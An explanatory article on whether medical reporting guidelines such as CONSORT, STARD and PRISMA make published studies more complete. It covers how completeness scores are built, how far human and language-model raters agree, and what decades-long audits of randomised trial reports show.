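# Do reporting guidelines make published studies more complete? The evidence from medicine and what it predicts for AI evaluation

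## What reporting guidelines are and how they are supposed to work

A reporting guideline is a published list of the minimum information that reports of a given kind of study should include. It usually comes with a checklist, whose entries are called items, and a longer paper that explains the reason for each item. Medicine has used such guidelines since the mid-1990s, chiefly CONSORT for randomised trials, STARD for studies of diagnostic tests and PRISMA for systematic reviews. For almost as long, researchers have asked whether the guidelines make published papers more complete. The question now matters outside medicine too, because machine-learning conferences have authors fill in checklists and AI developers publish model reports, often titled "system card" or "model card", that describe an AI model and its evaluations. A checklist for model reports would rest on the same idea as medicine's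 guidelines, that listing the required information makes reports more complete.

### What an incomplete report hides

In September 2000 the medical journal *JAMA* published the results of CLASS, a trial of the painkiller celecoxib in patients with arthritis. Older painkillers such as ibuprofen and diclofenac can cause stomach ulcers, and the trial tested whether celecoxib caused fewer than those two. The article, *Gastrointestinal toxicity with celecoxib*, described 8,059 patients at 386 sites in the United States and Canada and gave results for the first six months of treatment. In that period, patients on celecoxib had fewer symptomatic ulcers and ulcer complications combined than patients on the older drugs.

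Jüni, Rutjes and Dieppe (2002), in *Are selective COX 2 inhibitors superior to traditional non steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs?*, compared the published CLASS article with the fuller information held by the US Food and Drug Administration. CLASS turned out to be two separate trials, with planned follow-up of up to 15 months in one and 12 in the other. The primary outcome in the protocols was ulcer complications (bleeding, perforation or obstruction), which did not include symptomatic ulcers. Over the whole follow-up, the groups had similar numbers of complications, and almost all of those in the second half of the trials occurred in patients on celecoxib. According to Jüni and colleagues, the investigators had these results when they submitted the manuscript but did not give them to the journal.

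Readers of the article could not tell whether the advantage lasted beyond six months, or whether the investigators had planned the six-month cut-off or chosen it after collecting the data. The investigators defended the cut-off by saying that many patients had dropped out later, and unevenly between the groups. Jüni and colleagues replied that withdrawals had risen gradually, with no jump after six months. Readers could have judged this dispute for themselves if the article had included the longer-term data. *JAMA* was among the first journals to adopt CONSORT (Altman 1996, *Better reporting of randomised controlled trials*), four years before CLASS appeared.

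Most omissions are more ordinary than this one. *Is the study treatment replicable by clinicians?*, by Glasziou, Meats and colleagues, quotes a trial report that described a salt-reduction programme only as individual and weekly group counselling at first, then less intensive counselling and support. An earlier paper, cited in the report, specified ten weekly 90-minute group sessions with a nutritionist, food diaries on at least six days a week, and urine tests. A doctor with only the later report could believe the result and still be unable to offer the treatment. Glasziou and colleagues asked two practising clinicians to judge, for each of 80 reports, whether they could use the treatment on a patient the next day. Only about half of the descriptions were good enough. *What is missing from descriptions of treatment in trials and reviews?* (Glasziou, Meats and colleagues, 2008) also describes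 a researcher who tested graded exercise for chronic fatigue syndrome and had to write a second article with a fuller "prescription" after many requests from doctors and patients.

### The main guidelines

CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials) covers randomised trials, in which chance decides which treatment each patient gets. Two groups had published separate proposals in 1994, and CONSORT merged them in 1996 into a list of 21 items. The 2001 revision had 22 items and the 2010 revision had 25. *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sets out the current version, which has 30 items and a diagram that tracks patients from enrolment to analysis. Several items have parts, so the list has 42 separate entries. Extensions add items for particular designs or topics, such as trials that randomise whole clinics or villages, or the reporting of harms.

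The CONSORT item on allocation concealment comes up in nearly all the research on the subject. Allocation concealment means keeping those who enrol patients from knowing which treatment the next patient will get. A doctor who knows that the next place in the trial is a placebo may, with the best intentions, hold back a very sick patient until the place after it. The two groups then differ before treatment begins. This raises the risk of bias, the chance that a study's design or conduct pushed its result away from the truth. To satisfy the item, authors name the mechanism they used, such as a central telephone line or sealed, opaque, numbered envelopes. Schulz, Altman and Moher (2010), in *CONSORT 2010 Statement*, reworded the item to require the mechanism because they wanted the actual steps rather than vague assurances.

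STARD (Standards for Reporting Diagnostic Accuracy) covers studies that compare a medical test with a reference standard, the best available way of establishing who has the disease. These studies usually report sensitivity, the share of people with the disease who test positive, and specificity, the share of people without it who test negative. The 2003 list had 25 items and the 2015 list has 30. One item is whether the participants were a consecutive, random or convenience series, which is included because sensitivity and specificity vary with the people tested. Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues (2015) note in *STARD 2015* that figures from a study whose only participants without the disease are healthy volunteers may not hold in a clinic, where people without the disease are often ill with something else.

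PRISMA (Preferred Reporting Items for Systematic Reviews and Meta-Analyses) covers systematic reviews, in which researchers use a stated method to search for all the studies on a question and often pool their results. The 2009 and 2020 versions both have 27 items, though the 2020 version divides many of them into parts. One item covers the search strategy, which reviewers were expected to report in full for at least one database under the 2009 version and for every database, register and website under the 2020 version. Without the full strategy, readers cannot rerun the search or tell whether the reviewers were likely to have missed studies.

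Two others will come up in passing: STROBE, for observational studies, and ARRIVE, for research on animals.

All of these lists cover what authors report, and a well-reported study can still be a bad one. Altman's example is alternate allocation, in which every second patient gets the new treatment, so anyone can predict which treatment the next patient will get. A paper can describe this method clearly, but the method is still poor. For this reason, *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) warns against using the checklist to grade a trial's quality.

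### From published list to changed paper

For a guideline to improve a paper, several things have to happen in order. A group publishes the guideline, journals endorse it, and authors learn that it exists and use it while writing. Somebody then checks the manuscript against the guideline, and the authors revise it.

Publication and endorsement have mostly gone well. The 2003 STARD list appeared in two dozen journals, and more than 200 have since adopted it, according to *Updating standards for reporting diagnostic accuracy* (Korevaar, Cohen and colleagues, 2016). Reaching authors is harder. To spread the 2015 version, the STARD team wrote to the editors of 28 journals that had run editorials or news items about the old one, and to the editors of the 100 journals that publish the most diagnostic accuracy studies. Authors would mostly have had to hear of it from those editors. When the team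 tried out a draft on four radiology residents, three had heard of STARD and two had used it, both to appraise someone else's paper for a journal club. Four people are too few to generalize from, but they show that a researcher can know and use a guideline without writing a paper from it.

A team that kept no record of who could see the allocation list cannot report it two years later, so Schulz and colleagues advise researchers to start a trial with the final publication in mind. An author who first sees the checklist on a journal's submission page has every reason to look up some page numbers and move on. This is box-ticking, or filling in a checklist without changing the paper or the research. Korevaar and colleagues, from the STARD team, note that most reporting guidelines were released without any user testing, and they conclude from ten years' experience that a checklist by itself is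 not enough. They would add tools based on it, such as templates with standard text for authors and ready-made comments for peer reviewers.

Losses along such a chain multiply. Glasziou and colleagues calculated that if the path from valid research to a treated patient has seven steps, each with an 80% success rate, only 21% of the benefit arrives (0.8 to the seventh power). At the same rate, the five steps that follow a guideline's publication would leave about a third of papers changed (0.8 to the fifth power is 0.33). The 80% is only illustrative. The steps are also not strictly in series, because an editor who sends a manuscript back for a missing item can get it from an author who has never heard of CONSORT. A strict check at the end could therefore make up for a good deal of ignorance earlier on.

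### Endorsement, enforcement, declared use and completeness

Much confusion in this field comes from treating four things as one. One of them is endorsement, a journal's statement that authors should or must follow a guideline. Schulz and colleagues counted more than 400 journals that had explicitly supported CONSORT by 2010, and expected such journals to cite it in their instructions to authors. Adding a sentence to the instructions takes a journal almost no work and may not change the manuscripts it receives.

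Enforcement means that editors or reviewers check that the items are in the paper, with consequences if they are not. The *BMJ* took an early step towards this on 1 January 1997, when it began requiring a completed checklist with each randomised trial, giving the manuscript page for each item. Editors were to use the checklist and pass it to the referees. This rule counts as enforcement only if someone checks the stated pages and a missing item leads to a request for revision or a rejection.

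Declared use means that the paper names a guideline, for example by saying in its methods section that the authors followed CONSORT. This does not show that the paper reports the items the guideline asks for, and even a completed checklist is not conclusive. One item on the 2001 CONSORT checklist covered both the criteria for admitting patients and the places where researchers collected the data. Schulz and colleagues point out that an author could enter a page number for it after reporting only the criteria. The 2010 version splits the item in two so that each half needs its own page number.

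Completeness, which many sources call adherence or compliance, is the share of applicable items that a paper reports. If 30 items apply to a paper and it reports 21, its completeness is 70%. Guidelines exist to increase this share. Measuring it requires someone to read the paper, and two readers do not always agree on whether an item is there. High completeness also doesn't show that the authors reported honestly. Schulz and colleagues acknowledge that a guideline might lead some authors to describe what the list calls for instead of what they did, and they suggest that reviewers compare papers with trial protocols and registers.

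### How researchers test guidelines, and why the results can differ

The oldest kind of test is the before-and-after comparison, which compares papers published before and after a guideline or policy, without random assignment. Moher, Schulz and Altman (2001) cite an early one. In three journals in 1994, 43 of 71 trial reports (61%) were unclear about allocation concealment. Four years later, after those journals had begun to require CONSORT, 30 of 77 (39%) were unclear, a drop of 22 percentage points (95% confidence interval 6 to 38). Some of that improvement might have happened without the guideline. Statisticians had been complaining about trial reports for years before CONSORT appeared in 1996, and some authors may already have been responding. With only two points in time, the comparison can't show how much of the drop was due to CONSORT.

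Other researchers compare journals that endorse a guideline with journals that do not, over the same years. This controls for trends common to all journals, but the two groups may differ in other ways because journals choose whether to endorse. A journal with a statistician on staff and a high rejection rate may adopt CONSORT sooner and would have published clearer papers anyway. Hopewell and colleagues cite a large comparison of this kind as evidence for CONSORT but concede that it cannot prove a causal effect.

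Randomised experiments deal with both problems because chance decides which authors, reviewers or manuscripts get the checklist or writing tool. But they tend to be small and test a particular tool on people who know they are taking part. Surveys and interviews with authors can show why a checklist went unread or which items confused people, but they don't measure how complete the resulting papers are.

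These methods can give different answers without any of them being wrong, because they measure different steps in the process. A survey of journals' instructions measures only endorsement. An audit of published papers measures the end result, but if reporting is poor, it can't show whether authors had never heard of the guideline or had filled in the checklist without improving the paper. Korevaar and colleagues cite a randomised experiment in which a writing aid improved reports of trials, and in the same paper they describe the improvement since STARD's publication as modest. These findings don't conflict, even leaving aside that one concerns trials and the other diagnostic studies. In the experiment, the researchers gave authors the tool directly, whereas a guideline published in a journal has to reach them first.

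## How completeness is scored and how far the scores can be trusted

Almost all the evidence on reporting guidelines, from simple before-and-after comparisons to randomised experiments, depends on auditors reading papers and marking which items they report. Auditors make several choices when they do this, and those choices can change the same paper's score by thirty points.

### How an audit works

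A radiology audit shows the usual steps. In *Has the quality of reporting improved since it became mandatory*, Stahl, Tietz and colleagues (2023) examined whether papers in the journal *Radiology* became more complete after February 2016, when the journal made reporting checklists compulsory. They searched the MEDLINE database and the journal's website for diagnostic accuracy studies from 2015 and 2019. Two reviewers independently checked the candidates, leaving 66 papers, 39 from 2015 and 27 from 2019.

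Next they adapted the STARD 2015 list for scoring. Four items ask about both the test under study and the reference standard, so the team split each into two parts worth half a point each. They dropped the item on the reason for choosing the reference standard. Authors need to give that reason only if alternatives exist, so when a paper omits it, a rater can't tell whether the authors forgot or had no alternative to discuss. The final form had 29 items in 33 parts.

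The two reviewers practised on four papers and discussed how they interpreted each item. Then each scored all 66 papers alone, marking every part yes or no. They settled disagreements in meetings, and a third reviewer decided the rest. The median paper reported 18.5 of the 29 items, or 64%.

*Methods and results of studies on reporting guideline adherence are poorly reported* (Dal Santo, Rice and colleagues, 2023) examined 148 audits from 2020 to 2022 that used CONSORT, PRISMA, STARD or STROBE. Of these, 76% had two or more independent raters, but only 14 audits (10%) explained what a paper had to contain for each item to count as reported, in enough detail for someone else to repeat the scoring. Six audits concluded in their abstracts that reporting was adequate, but none of the six explained how the raters had scored the items.

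### One paper, four scores

The basic formula is:

Completeness = items reported ÷ items applicable

Suppose a paper is scored on a ten-item checklist. It reports five items completely and three partially, and leaves one out. The tenth item, on blinding, doesn't apply because everyone in the trial knew the treatment, so the denominator is nine. The formula doesn't specify how to count the three partial items, and some auditors use a denominator of ten, counting the inapplicable item as a failure.

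| Scoring rule | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Partial counts as missing | 5 ÷ 9 | 56% |
| Partial earns half credit | 6.5 ÷ 9 | 72% |
| Partial counts as complete | 8 ÷ 9 | 89% |
| Partial earns half credit, inapplicable item counts as a failure | 6.5 ÷ 10 | 65% |

Auditors have no standard way of scoring completeness. In the sample that Dal Santo and colleagues examined, 45% of audits scored items yes or no, 41% used more levels, such as full, partial and missing, and 13% did not report their scoring method.

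The treatment of inapplicable items also affects completeness scores in real data. In *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Identify Adherence to CONSORT* (He, Bian and colleagues, 2025), trained methodologists judged 150 trial reports on 37 CONSORT sub-items each, for a total of 5,550 judgments. They marked 3,868 sub-items as adequately reported, 847 as not adequately reported, and 835 as not applicable. Completeness is 82% with the inapplicable ones excluded from the denominator and 70% with them included.

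Even with yes-or-no scoring, a rater still has to decide whether a half-reported item earns a yes. In *Uniformity in measuring adherence to reporting guidelines*, Heus, Damen and colleagues (2019) tried to set the rules in advance for TRIPOD, a guideline for papers on prediction models that estimate a patient's chance of having or developing a disease. One TRIPOD item asks for the study setting, including the number and location of centres. Their form splits this item into three yes-or-no questions, and an item normally counts as reported only if every applicable question gets a yes. A paper that gives the setting and the number of centres but not their locations gets no credit for the item. The total number of items also depends on the kind of study, from 30 for a paper that only develops a model to 36 for one that develops a model and tests it on new patients.

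Heus and colleagues found that items with phrases like "if relevant" were the hardest to score, because the rater has to decide whether the item applies before judging whether it was reported. They advise auditors to record the answer to each small question separately so that they can recompute the total under a different rule. The formula also gives every item the same weight, so a missing funding statement lowers a trial report's score as much as a missing account of allocation concealment.

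### How well human raters agree

Raw agreement between two raters can be misleading. Suppose each marks 90% of items as reported. Even if they marked at random, they would agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 plus 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

Kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If those two raters agreed on 85% of items, kappa would be 0.03 ÷ 0.18, or about 0.17, which is poor. The two *Radiology* reviewers also agreed on 85% of their judgments (1,859 of 2,178), but their kappa was 0.70. Their papers left out many more items, so chance would have produced agreement only about half the time. By a common convention, kappa values from 0.41 to 0.60 are moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 substantial, and above 0.80 almost perfect.

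A single kappa for a whole checklist mixes easy items with hard ones. *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance* (Tsybulnik, Gillette and Heston, 2026) quotes figures from a 2001 audit by Moher, Jones and Lepage in which two trained reviewers scored trial reports. The reviewers agreed completely on whether a paper gave its inclusion criteria, its exclusion criteria and the point estimate of the result. Kappa was only 0.53 on whether it reported allocation concealment and 0.54 on whether it reported deviations from the protocol.

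Training improves agreement between raters to a degree. Jiang, Vorland and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRIT-CONSORT-TM*, had experts label which of 83 items appeared in each of 200 articles, half of them trial protocols and half reports of results. Agreement on whether an item was present, measured by a statistic closely related to kappa, rose from 0.68 on the first five trials to 0.77 on the last eleven that the experts labelled in duplicate. The researchers had already left out items they thought too subjective to rate reliably, such as the study's background and the interpretation of its results.

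Narrower questions may help more. Many of the same researchers also rated what appear to be the same 200 articles on 119 specific questions, such as whether the paper gives a drug's dose, how often patients take it and for how long. Jiang, Ying and colleagues report a kappa of 0.94 in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Assessing the Adherence*. Some of the rise could come from practice on the earlier task, but the result fits the TRIPOD team's advice to break items up.

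### Raters who know whose paper they are reading

Two raters can agree and still share a bias. The *Radiology* reviewers knew each paper's journal, year and authors, so they knew which papers came after the checklist became compulsory. A reviewer who expects the rule to work may score a borderline 2019 paper more generously. The median rose by 1.5 items out of 29, and a little leniency on each 2019 paper could produce that. Leniency is unlikely to explain the largest single change, in participant flow diagrams, which 38% of papers had in 2015 and 96% in 2019. Blinding is awkward because raters would need copies without dates or journal names, and a sentence saying that the authors followed STARD would still reveal which group a paper belonged to.

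Guideline developers also help measure adherence to their own guidelines. The 2001 audit that produced the kappas of 0.53 and 0.54 lists the CONSORT Group among its authors, and the TRIPOD steering committee built the form for measuring adherence to TRIPOD. Developers gain from finding poor reporting before a guideline comes out, because it justifies having one, and from finding improvement afterwards.

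On the other hand, developers know the items best and may document their scoring better than outsiders do. Only four of the 148 audits in the sample from Dal Santo and colleagues gave both repeatable scoring rules and full results for every paper, which let outsiders recheck the scores. Researchers preparing a new guideline carried out three of those four, to measure reporting before they published it. Two members of Dal Santo's team helped write the three audits, as they declare, so the team was partly judging its own members' work.

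### Language models as raters

Scoring by hand is slow, so auditors have begun using large language models to read the papers. Researchers have used one to audit 21,041 trials.

Tsybulnik and colleagues tested how much completeness scores depend on which model does the scoring. They took 20 immunology trials from 2015 and 2016, all from journals that required authors to follow CONSORT, and uploaded the papers to ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the same prompt. Each model scored each of the 37 sub-items on the 2010 checklist as one point, half a point or zero. The mean scores were 80.8% for ChatGPT-4o, 64.4% for Gemini and 54.7% for Claude. ChatGPT-4o scored five papers at 90% or above, and the other two models scored none that high.

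The models' scores also differed item by item. Kappa was 0.31 between Claude and ChatGPT-4o, 0.37 between ChatGPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.49 between Claude and Gemini, even with a version of kappa that counts a half-point difference as a smaller disagreement than a full point. The researchers compare these values with kappas of 0.53 and 0.54 between human raters, but those come from items that people find hard. The 0.70 from *Radiology*, which covers a whole checklist, is a fairer comparison, though it involved a different guideline and only yes-or-no marks. All three models nearly always agreed on background, objectives and the main statistical methods. They differed most on why the trial ended or was stopped, then on how similar the blinded treatments were and what happened to patients lost after randomisation. On the most disputed items, ChatGPT-4o gave full marks far more often than the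 others, which suggests the models differ more in strictness than in ability to find the text.

No human scored the 20 trials, so we can't tell which model was most accurate. Each model also read each paper only once, so some of the disagreement between models may be variation that a single model would show if it scored the same paper twice. Tsybulnik and colleagues also counted inapplicable sub-items as failures and divided every score by 37. In the 150 trials that He's methodologists read, an average of 5.6 sub-items per paper did not apply. At that rate a flawless paper would score only 85%, so ChatGPT-4o may have reached 90% on five papers by giving credit for sub-items that didn't apply.

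He and colleagues did have a human standard, set by two methodologists who judged each of the 150 papers and a senior colleague who settled their disagreements. They then gave the papers to 16 language models and measured performance with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a model finds most of the cases it should and raises few false alarms. The best models scored about 0.88 at identifying reported sub-items. At identifying omissions, the best score was 0.385 (GPT-5 mini), and GPT-4o scored 0.166. Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the two best models overall, was right on 80.6% of judgments, but a model that marked every sub-item as reported would have been right on 70%. Gemini's published kappa was 0.28. At its accuracy, kappa pooled over all 5,550 judgments would be at least 0.36, so 0.28 is probably an average over items. Both values are well below what trained people achieve.

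The test may have made the models look somewhat worse at finding omissions than they are. The prompt asked them to list only missing and inapplicable items, so anything a model overlooked counted as reported. The most common error was also partly a matter of convention. When a paper did not mention changes to the trial's methods, the models tended to label the item inapplicable, while the methodologists considered it unreported. The *Radiology* team had the same difficulty with papers that did not mention changes, and dropped the item. Other errors were plain misreadings, such as treating a description of how researchers generated the random sequence as evidence of allocation concealment.

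Specific questions seem to work well for models as well as people. On the 119 questions described above, GPT-4o had an average F1 score of 0.856, measured against a human standard. However, always guessing the most common answer to each question scored 0.764, so much of the model's apparent skill comes from questions on which papers rarely differ. Stronger models released since these tests may catch more omissions, but someone would still need to decide what it means when a paper doesn't mention something.

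### Which comparisons hold up

A comparison within one audit can be useful even when its absolute scores are inaccurate. If a rater scores papers from 2010 and 2020 by the same rules and is ten points too generous to both, the difference between the scores stays about right. *TRIPOD statement*, a before-and-after audit of prediction-model papers, used one form throughout and found completeness of 74% before the guideline and 76% after it (95% confidence interval for the difference −4 to 7 points). A critic could dispute the 74% and still accept that completeness had changed little.

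The size of a difference is less certain than its existence. Suppose a later paper matches the ten-item paper but completes its three partial items. The score rises from 56% to 89% if partial items count as missing and from 72% to 89% if they get half credit, but stays at 89% if they count as complete. An auditor who publishes only one of these results is making a choice for the reader that greatly affects the reported improvement.

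The rater's errors also have to be the same for both sets of papers, which is why blinding matters. A language model has no stake in the result, but one that marks missing items as reported will understate any real improvement, because it counts items the older papers left out. Auditors who use a language model should keep the model, its version and the prompt fixed, and check a sample from each period by hand.

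Scores from different audits are hard to compare. He's methodologists found 82% of applicable sub-items adequately reported, while Jiang, Vorland and colleagues found 75.6% of CONSORT items present in their 100 reports of trial results. The second team used a fixed list with no category for inapplicable items, and on that basis He's figure falls to 70%, below theirs. The teams also used different criteria, since Jiang and Vorland's experts recorded only whether an item was present, not whether it was reported as CONSORT recommends. Heus and colleagues cite the same problem with STARD, where audits differed in how many items they scored and what they required for each.

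Scores for single explicit items are easier to compare across audits than total scores. Raters seldom disagree about whether a paper states its inclusion criteria, so a reader can reasonably compare two audits' figures for that item if the samples are similar. To compare figures for allocation concealment, the reader would first need to see both audits' scoring rules, and nine audits in ten don't give them in full.

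## Randomised trial reports since 1966

Several large audits have scored randomised trial reports from many years by the same rules, and all found that reporting improved. The audits differ widely on how complete reports are now, and none shows how much of the improvement came from CONSORT.

### An audit of 21,041 trials

Srinivasan, Berkowitz and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Analysis of Reporting Quality of Randomized Clinical Trial Articles*, applied the CONSORT checklist to nearly six decades of papers. They found 53,137 open-access trial reports in PubMed, the main public index of medical papers, and obtained the full text of 21,041. For each checklist item, they gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, the whole article and asked it to judge whether the article met the item, explain why, and state its confidence.

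Mean completeness was 27.3% for papers from 1966 to 1990, 33.9% for 1990 to 2000 and 57.0% for 2010 to 2024. The early score is low partly because Srinivasan and colleagues used one checklist throughout, so a paper from 1975 lost marks for not saying where readers could find the trial protocol, which no guideline then asked for. They accept that the earliest figure reflects a lack of guidance rather than a failure to follow it.

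Scores ranged from 35.2% in pharmacology to 63.4% in urology and nephrology. These figures pool all the years, so a field with many old papers would score low even if its recent ones scored as high as any other field's. The fields also differ greatly in size, with 78,542 judgements for pharmacology and 4,966 for urology and nephrology.

Two sets of numbers in the paper are inconsistent. The team counts 2,771, 1,969, 3,765 and 10,447 trials in its four periods, a total of 18,952, which is 2,089 short of the 21,041 trials in the study. Most of the missing trials are probably recent, because the team gives 2014 as the median year of publication, which is impossible if fewer than half of the 21,041 trials appeared from 2010 onwards. The team also describes the 57.0% for the last period as a 26.7% increase, but the increase from 33.9%, the nearest earlier figure in the text, is 68%. A 26.7% increase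 to 57.0% has to start at 45%, which is probably the mean for 2000 to 2010, a figure missing from the written results.

### Correcting for what the model missed

The team first tested the model on 50 trial reports in which people had already marked the sentences that covered each CONSORT item. Precision was 0.97, meaning that 97% of the items the model marked as reported really were. Recall was 0.77, so the model overlooked nearly a quarter of the items that were there. A rater with these errors scores papers too low, and the two numbers give the size of the shortfall:

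True rate = measured rate × precision ÷ recall

If the model marks 57 of 100 items as reported, about 55 of them actually are (57 × 0.97). If those 55 are only 77% of the items actually reported, the true number is about 72 (55.3 ÷ 0.77).

The 72% is only illustrative, because the 57% comes only from judgements in which the model declared high confidence, about 91% of the total. Srinivasan and colleagues discarded the rest, all of medium confidence, on which the F1 score was 0.31. On the judgements they kept, precision was 0.97 and F1 was 0.95, which implies recall of about 0.93. With that recall in the formula, 57% becomes 59%. Both corrections assume that error rates measured on 50 papers hold for all 21,041.

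The team also dropped four items: changes to the methods after the trial began, changes to the outcomes, interim analyses and stopping rules, and the reason the trial ended. Many trials have nothing to report under these headings, and the model tended to count that as an omission. Fewer than 5% of papers got credit for any of the four. Keeping them in the 37-part list would have lowered the latest figure from 57% to about 51%.

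Four members of the team then read the model's reasoning on 70 papers spread across the periods. They judged 81% of its decisions correct, 10% partly correct and 8% wrong. The 91.7% agreement the team cites in its discussion includes the partly correct decisions. The reviewers could see the model's answers, which makes it easier to agree than scoring a paper from scratch. On ten papers the team scored twice, kappa between the reviewers was 0.64.

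The choice of correction can therefore move the latest figure by about 20 points, but it can't easily remove the rise. Papers from before 1990 could have been as complete as recent ones only if the model missed more than half of what the old papers reported, compared with 7% for the recent ones. A gap that wide seems unlikely, although the model may well do worse on old papers, some of which survive only as poor scans, and just 11 of the 70 papers in the human check came from the earliest period.

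### Audits with other raters

Kilicoglu, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Methodology reporting improved over time in 176,469 randomized controlled trials*, covered eight times as many papers and looked only at methods. They used a classifier that labels each sentence with the CONSORT item it addresses. The group built it on BioBERT, a language model trained on biomedical text, according to its later paper *Text classification models for assessing the completeness of randomized controlled trial publications*. The share of papers describing the treatment rose from 79.1% in 1966 to 1990 to 87.5% in 2010 to 2018. The share reporting sequence generation, meaning how the researchers produced the random order of treatments, rose much more, from 10.8% to 41.8%.

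Kilicoglu and colleagues found differences of less than ten points between medical disciplines, while the audit of 21,041 trials found a 28-point spread. The two teams scored different items. Kilicoglu's sample was also larger and not limited to open-access papers, so the audit's wide spread may partly reflect which old papers are free online. I would not use that spread to rank fields, and an editor in pharmacology would want to see recent papers scored separately.

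Two audits reused human judgements from Cochrane, an organisation that produces systematic reviews of medical evidence. Two Cochrane reviewers assess each trial for risk of bias and mark a feature "unclear" if they lack the information to judge it. Dechartres, Trinquart and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution of poor reporting and inadequate methods over time*, collected these marks for 20,920 trials. Sequence generation was unclear in 69.1% of trials published from 1986 to 1990 and in 31.2% of those from 2011 to 2014. This improvement of 38 percentage points is fairly close to the 31 points that the sentence classifier found for the same item. The levels are far apart, since the reviewers had enough information on 69% of recent trials and the classifier found the item in 42%.

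*Trends and predictors of biomedical research quality, 1990–2015* (Catillon, 2019) combined six such judgements for each of 20,571 trials. The share of trials too poorly reported to judge fell from 42.5% in 1990 to 30.2% in 2015, or about five points a decade. Catillon calculates that at this pace it would take 50 years for 95% of trials to be adequately reported. The measure understates the problem, because a trial with one clear flaw counts as having inadequate methods rather than poor reporting, even if its report omits everything else. Across the whole sample, 35% of trials were classed as poorly reported, but 47% were unclear on sequence generation alone.

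Catillon also warns that reviewers may have learned more about recent trials from registries, protocols or the researchers themselves, so part of the gain could come from better access to information rather than better papers. The two audits also don't independently confirm each other, since both drew on Cochrane reviews from the same years.

### What else changed

The background trend is the improvement that would have happened without the guideline, and over decades it can be large. If completeness had risen by one point a year from 1977 to 2016 and CONSORT had no effect, the mean for the 20 years after 1996 would still be 20 points higher than the mean for the 20 years through 1996.

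Some evidence suggests such a trend. *Controlled Trials in Children*, an audit of paediatric trials from 1948 to 2006, found that scores for describing randomisation, blinding and dropouts increased over the whole period, even when the researchers left out the earliest years. This isn't proof, because a surge after 1996 could produce much of that result. In the audit of 21,041 trials, completeness rose by 6.6 points between the first two periods, and CONSORT existed for only the last few years of the second.

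Around the same time, more researchers were trained in trial methods, and online appendices gave authors more room than print word limits had allowed. Registration, in which researchers enter a trial's plan in a public database, also spread. Vinkers, Lamberink and colleagues (2021), in *The methodological quality of 176,620 randomized controlled trials*, found that about 47% of reports gave a registration number by the end of their study period, 1966 to 2018. Researchers who register a trial have to write down its main outcome and planned sample size, so they have that text ready for the paper. Appendices may have lowered the scores, because Srinivasan and colleagues read only the main article and gave no credit for methods that a team had moved to a separate protocol paper.

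Vinkers and colleagues also found that only about 20% of the latest reports mentioned CONSORT. These reports alone can't account for the 23-point rise in the overall mean between the 1990s and 2010–2024, because they would have needed to gain more than 100 points each. The other 80% must have improved too. Some of their authors probably followed CONSORT without naming it, or had editors who asked for the items, and others may have improved for unrelated reasons.

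### Looking for a break

The pattern that would point to the guideline is a break, a jump or a faster rise that starts soon after a release. Researchers look for one with an interrupted time series, which Hudson, Fielding and Ramsay (2019), in *Methodology and reporting characteristics of studies using interrupted time series design*, rank among the strongest designs without random assignment. The usual model is:

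Completeness in year t = a + b × t + c × after + d × years since release

*a* is the starting level and *b* is the background trend, the yearly rise before the release. "After" is 0 before the release and 1 from then on, so *c* is any sudden jump. "Years since release" stays at 0 until the release, so *d* is how much faster completeness rises afterwards. If the guideline did nothing, *c* and *d* should both be close to zero. For CONSORT, an effect seems more likely to appear in *d*, because journals adopted the guideline at different times and many trials published in 1998 had begun before it existed.

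To estimate *b*, researchers need several data points before the guideline's release, and most audits have too few. *A Systematic Evaluation of the Impact of STRICTA and CONSORT Recommendations*, on acupuncture trials, found that papers reported 23.2% of selected CONSORT items in 1994–95, 33.8% in 1999–2000 and 51.0% in 2004–05. Reporting improved faster after the 2001 revision than before it, but the study has only one point before CONSORT's release in 1996, so it cannot show the trend before then. In *Methodological reporting of randomized controlled trials in major hepato-gastroenterology journals*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2011) had only two points. They found that trials from 2008 were 5.7 times as likely as those from 1998 to report sequence generation, but a steady rise would give the same ratio as a jump in 2001.

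In a rough calculation from the audit of 21,041 trials, which uses the middle year of each period and 45% for 2000 to 2010, completeness rose by about 0.4 percentage points a year between the first two periods, then by 1.1 and 1.0 over the next two intervals. The pace more than doubled at roughly the time CONSORT was published in 1996. But the first period spans 25 years, and if most of its trials appeared towards the end, the early pace was faster than 0.4. Four averages also can't show whether the pace changed in 1996 rather than 1992 or 2000.

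None of the large audits was designed to test for a break in the trend. Dechartres and colleagues call their analysis descriptive, and Catillon says that the study identifies no causal mechanism. Srinivasan and colleagues note that much of the gain coincides with CONSORT's releases, but their tests only compared one period with another.

A smaller audit is more informative because it tracked the participant flow diagram, which CONSORT had specifically asked for. *Are Reports of Randomized Controlled Trials Improving over Time?* (To, Jones and colleagues, 2013) examined 284 trials of treatments for chronic conditions, published in the first three months of 1995, 2000, 2005 and 2010. The trials came from five general journals (such as the *BMJ* and *The Lancet*) and five specialist ones (such as *Diabetes* and *Circulation*). Two people independently checked each paper for a flow diagram and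 gave the paper a Jadad score, a five-point scale for how well a report describes randomisation, blinding and dropouts. Scores of three or more counted as high.

| Share of papers | 1995 | 2000 | 2005 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow diagram, general journals | 6.3% | 64.0% | 75.0% | 85.3% |
| Flow diagram, specialist journals | 6.7% | 9.1% | 22.9% | 83.7% |
| High Jadad score, general journals | 21.9% | 56.0% | 67.9% | 76.5% |
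| High Jadad score, specialist journals | 36.7% | 34.1% | 37.5% | 32.6% |

Few authors drew flow diagrams before CONSORT recommended them, so there was little earlier trend to account for. In general journals, the diagrams became common within four years of the first CONSORT statement. Specialist journals had the same statement available, but their share of papers with a diagram barely changed until after 2005, when it jumped by 61 percentage points. The 2010 revision can't explain that jump, because nearly all the papers in the sample had appeared before it came out in late March 2010. A general drift towards better reporting doesn't explain it well either, because the rise would have been more gradual. Changes in what the journals required seem the most likely cause, although To and colleagues did not record when each journal changed its policy.

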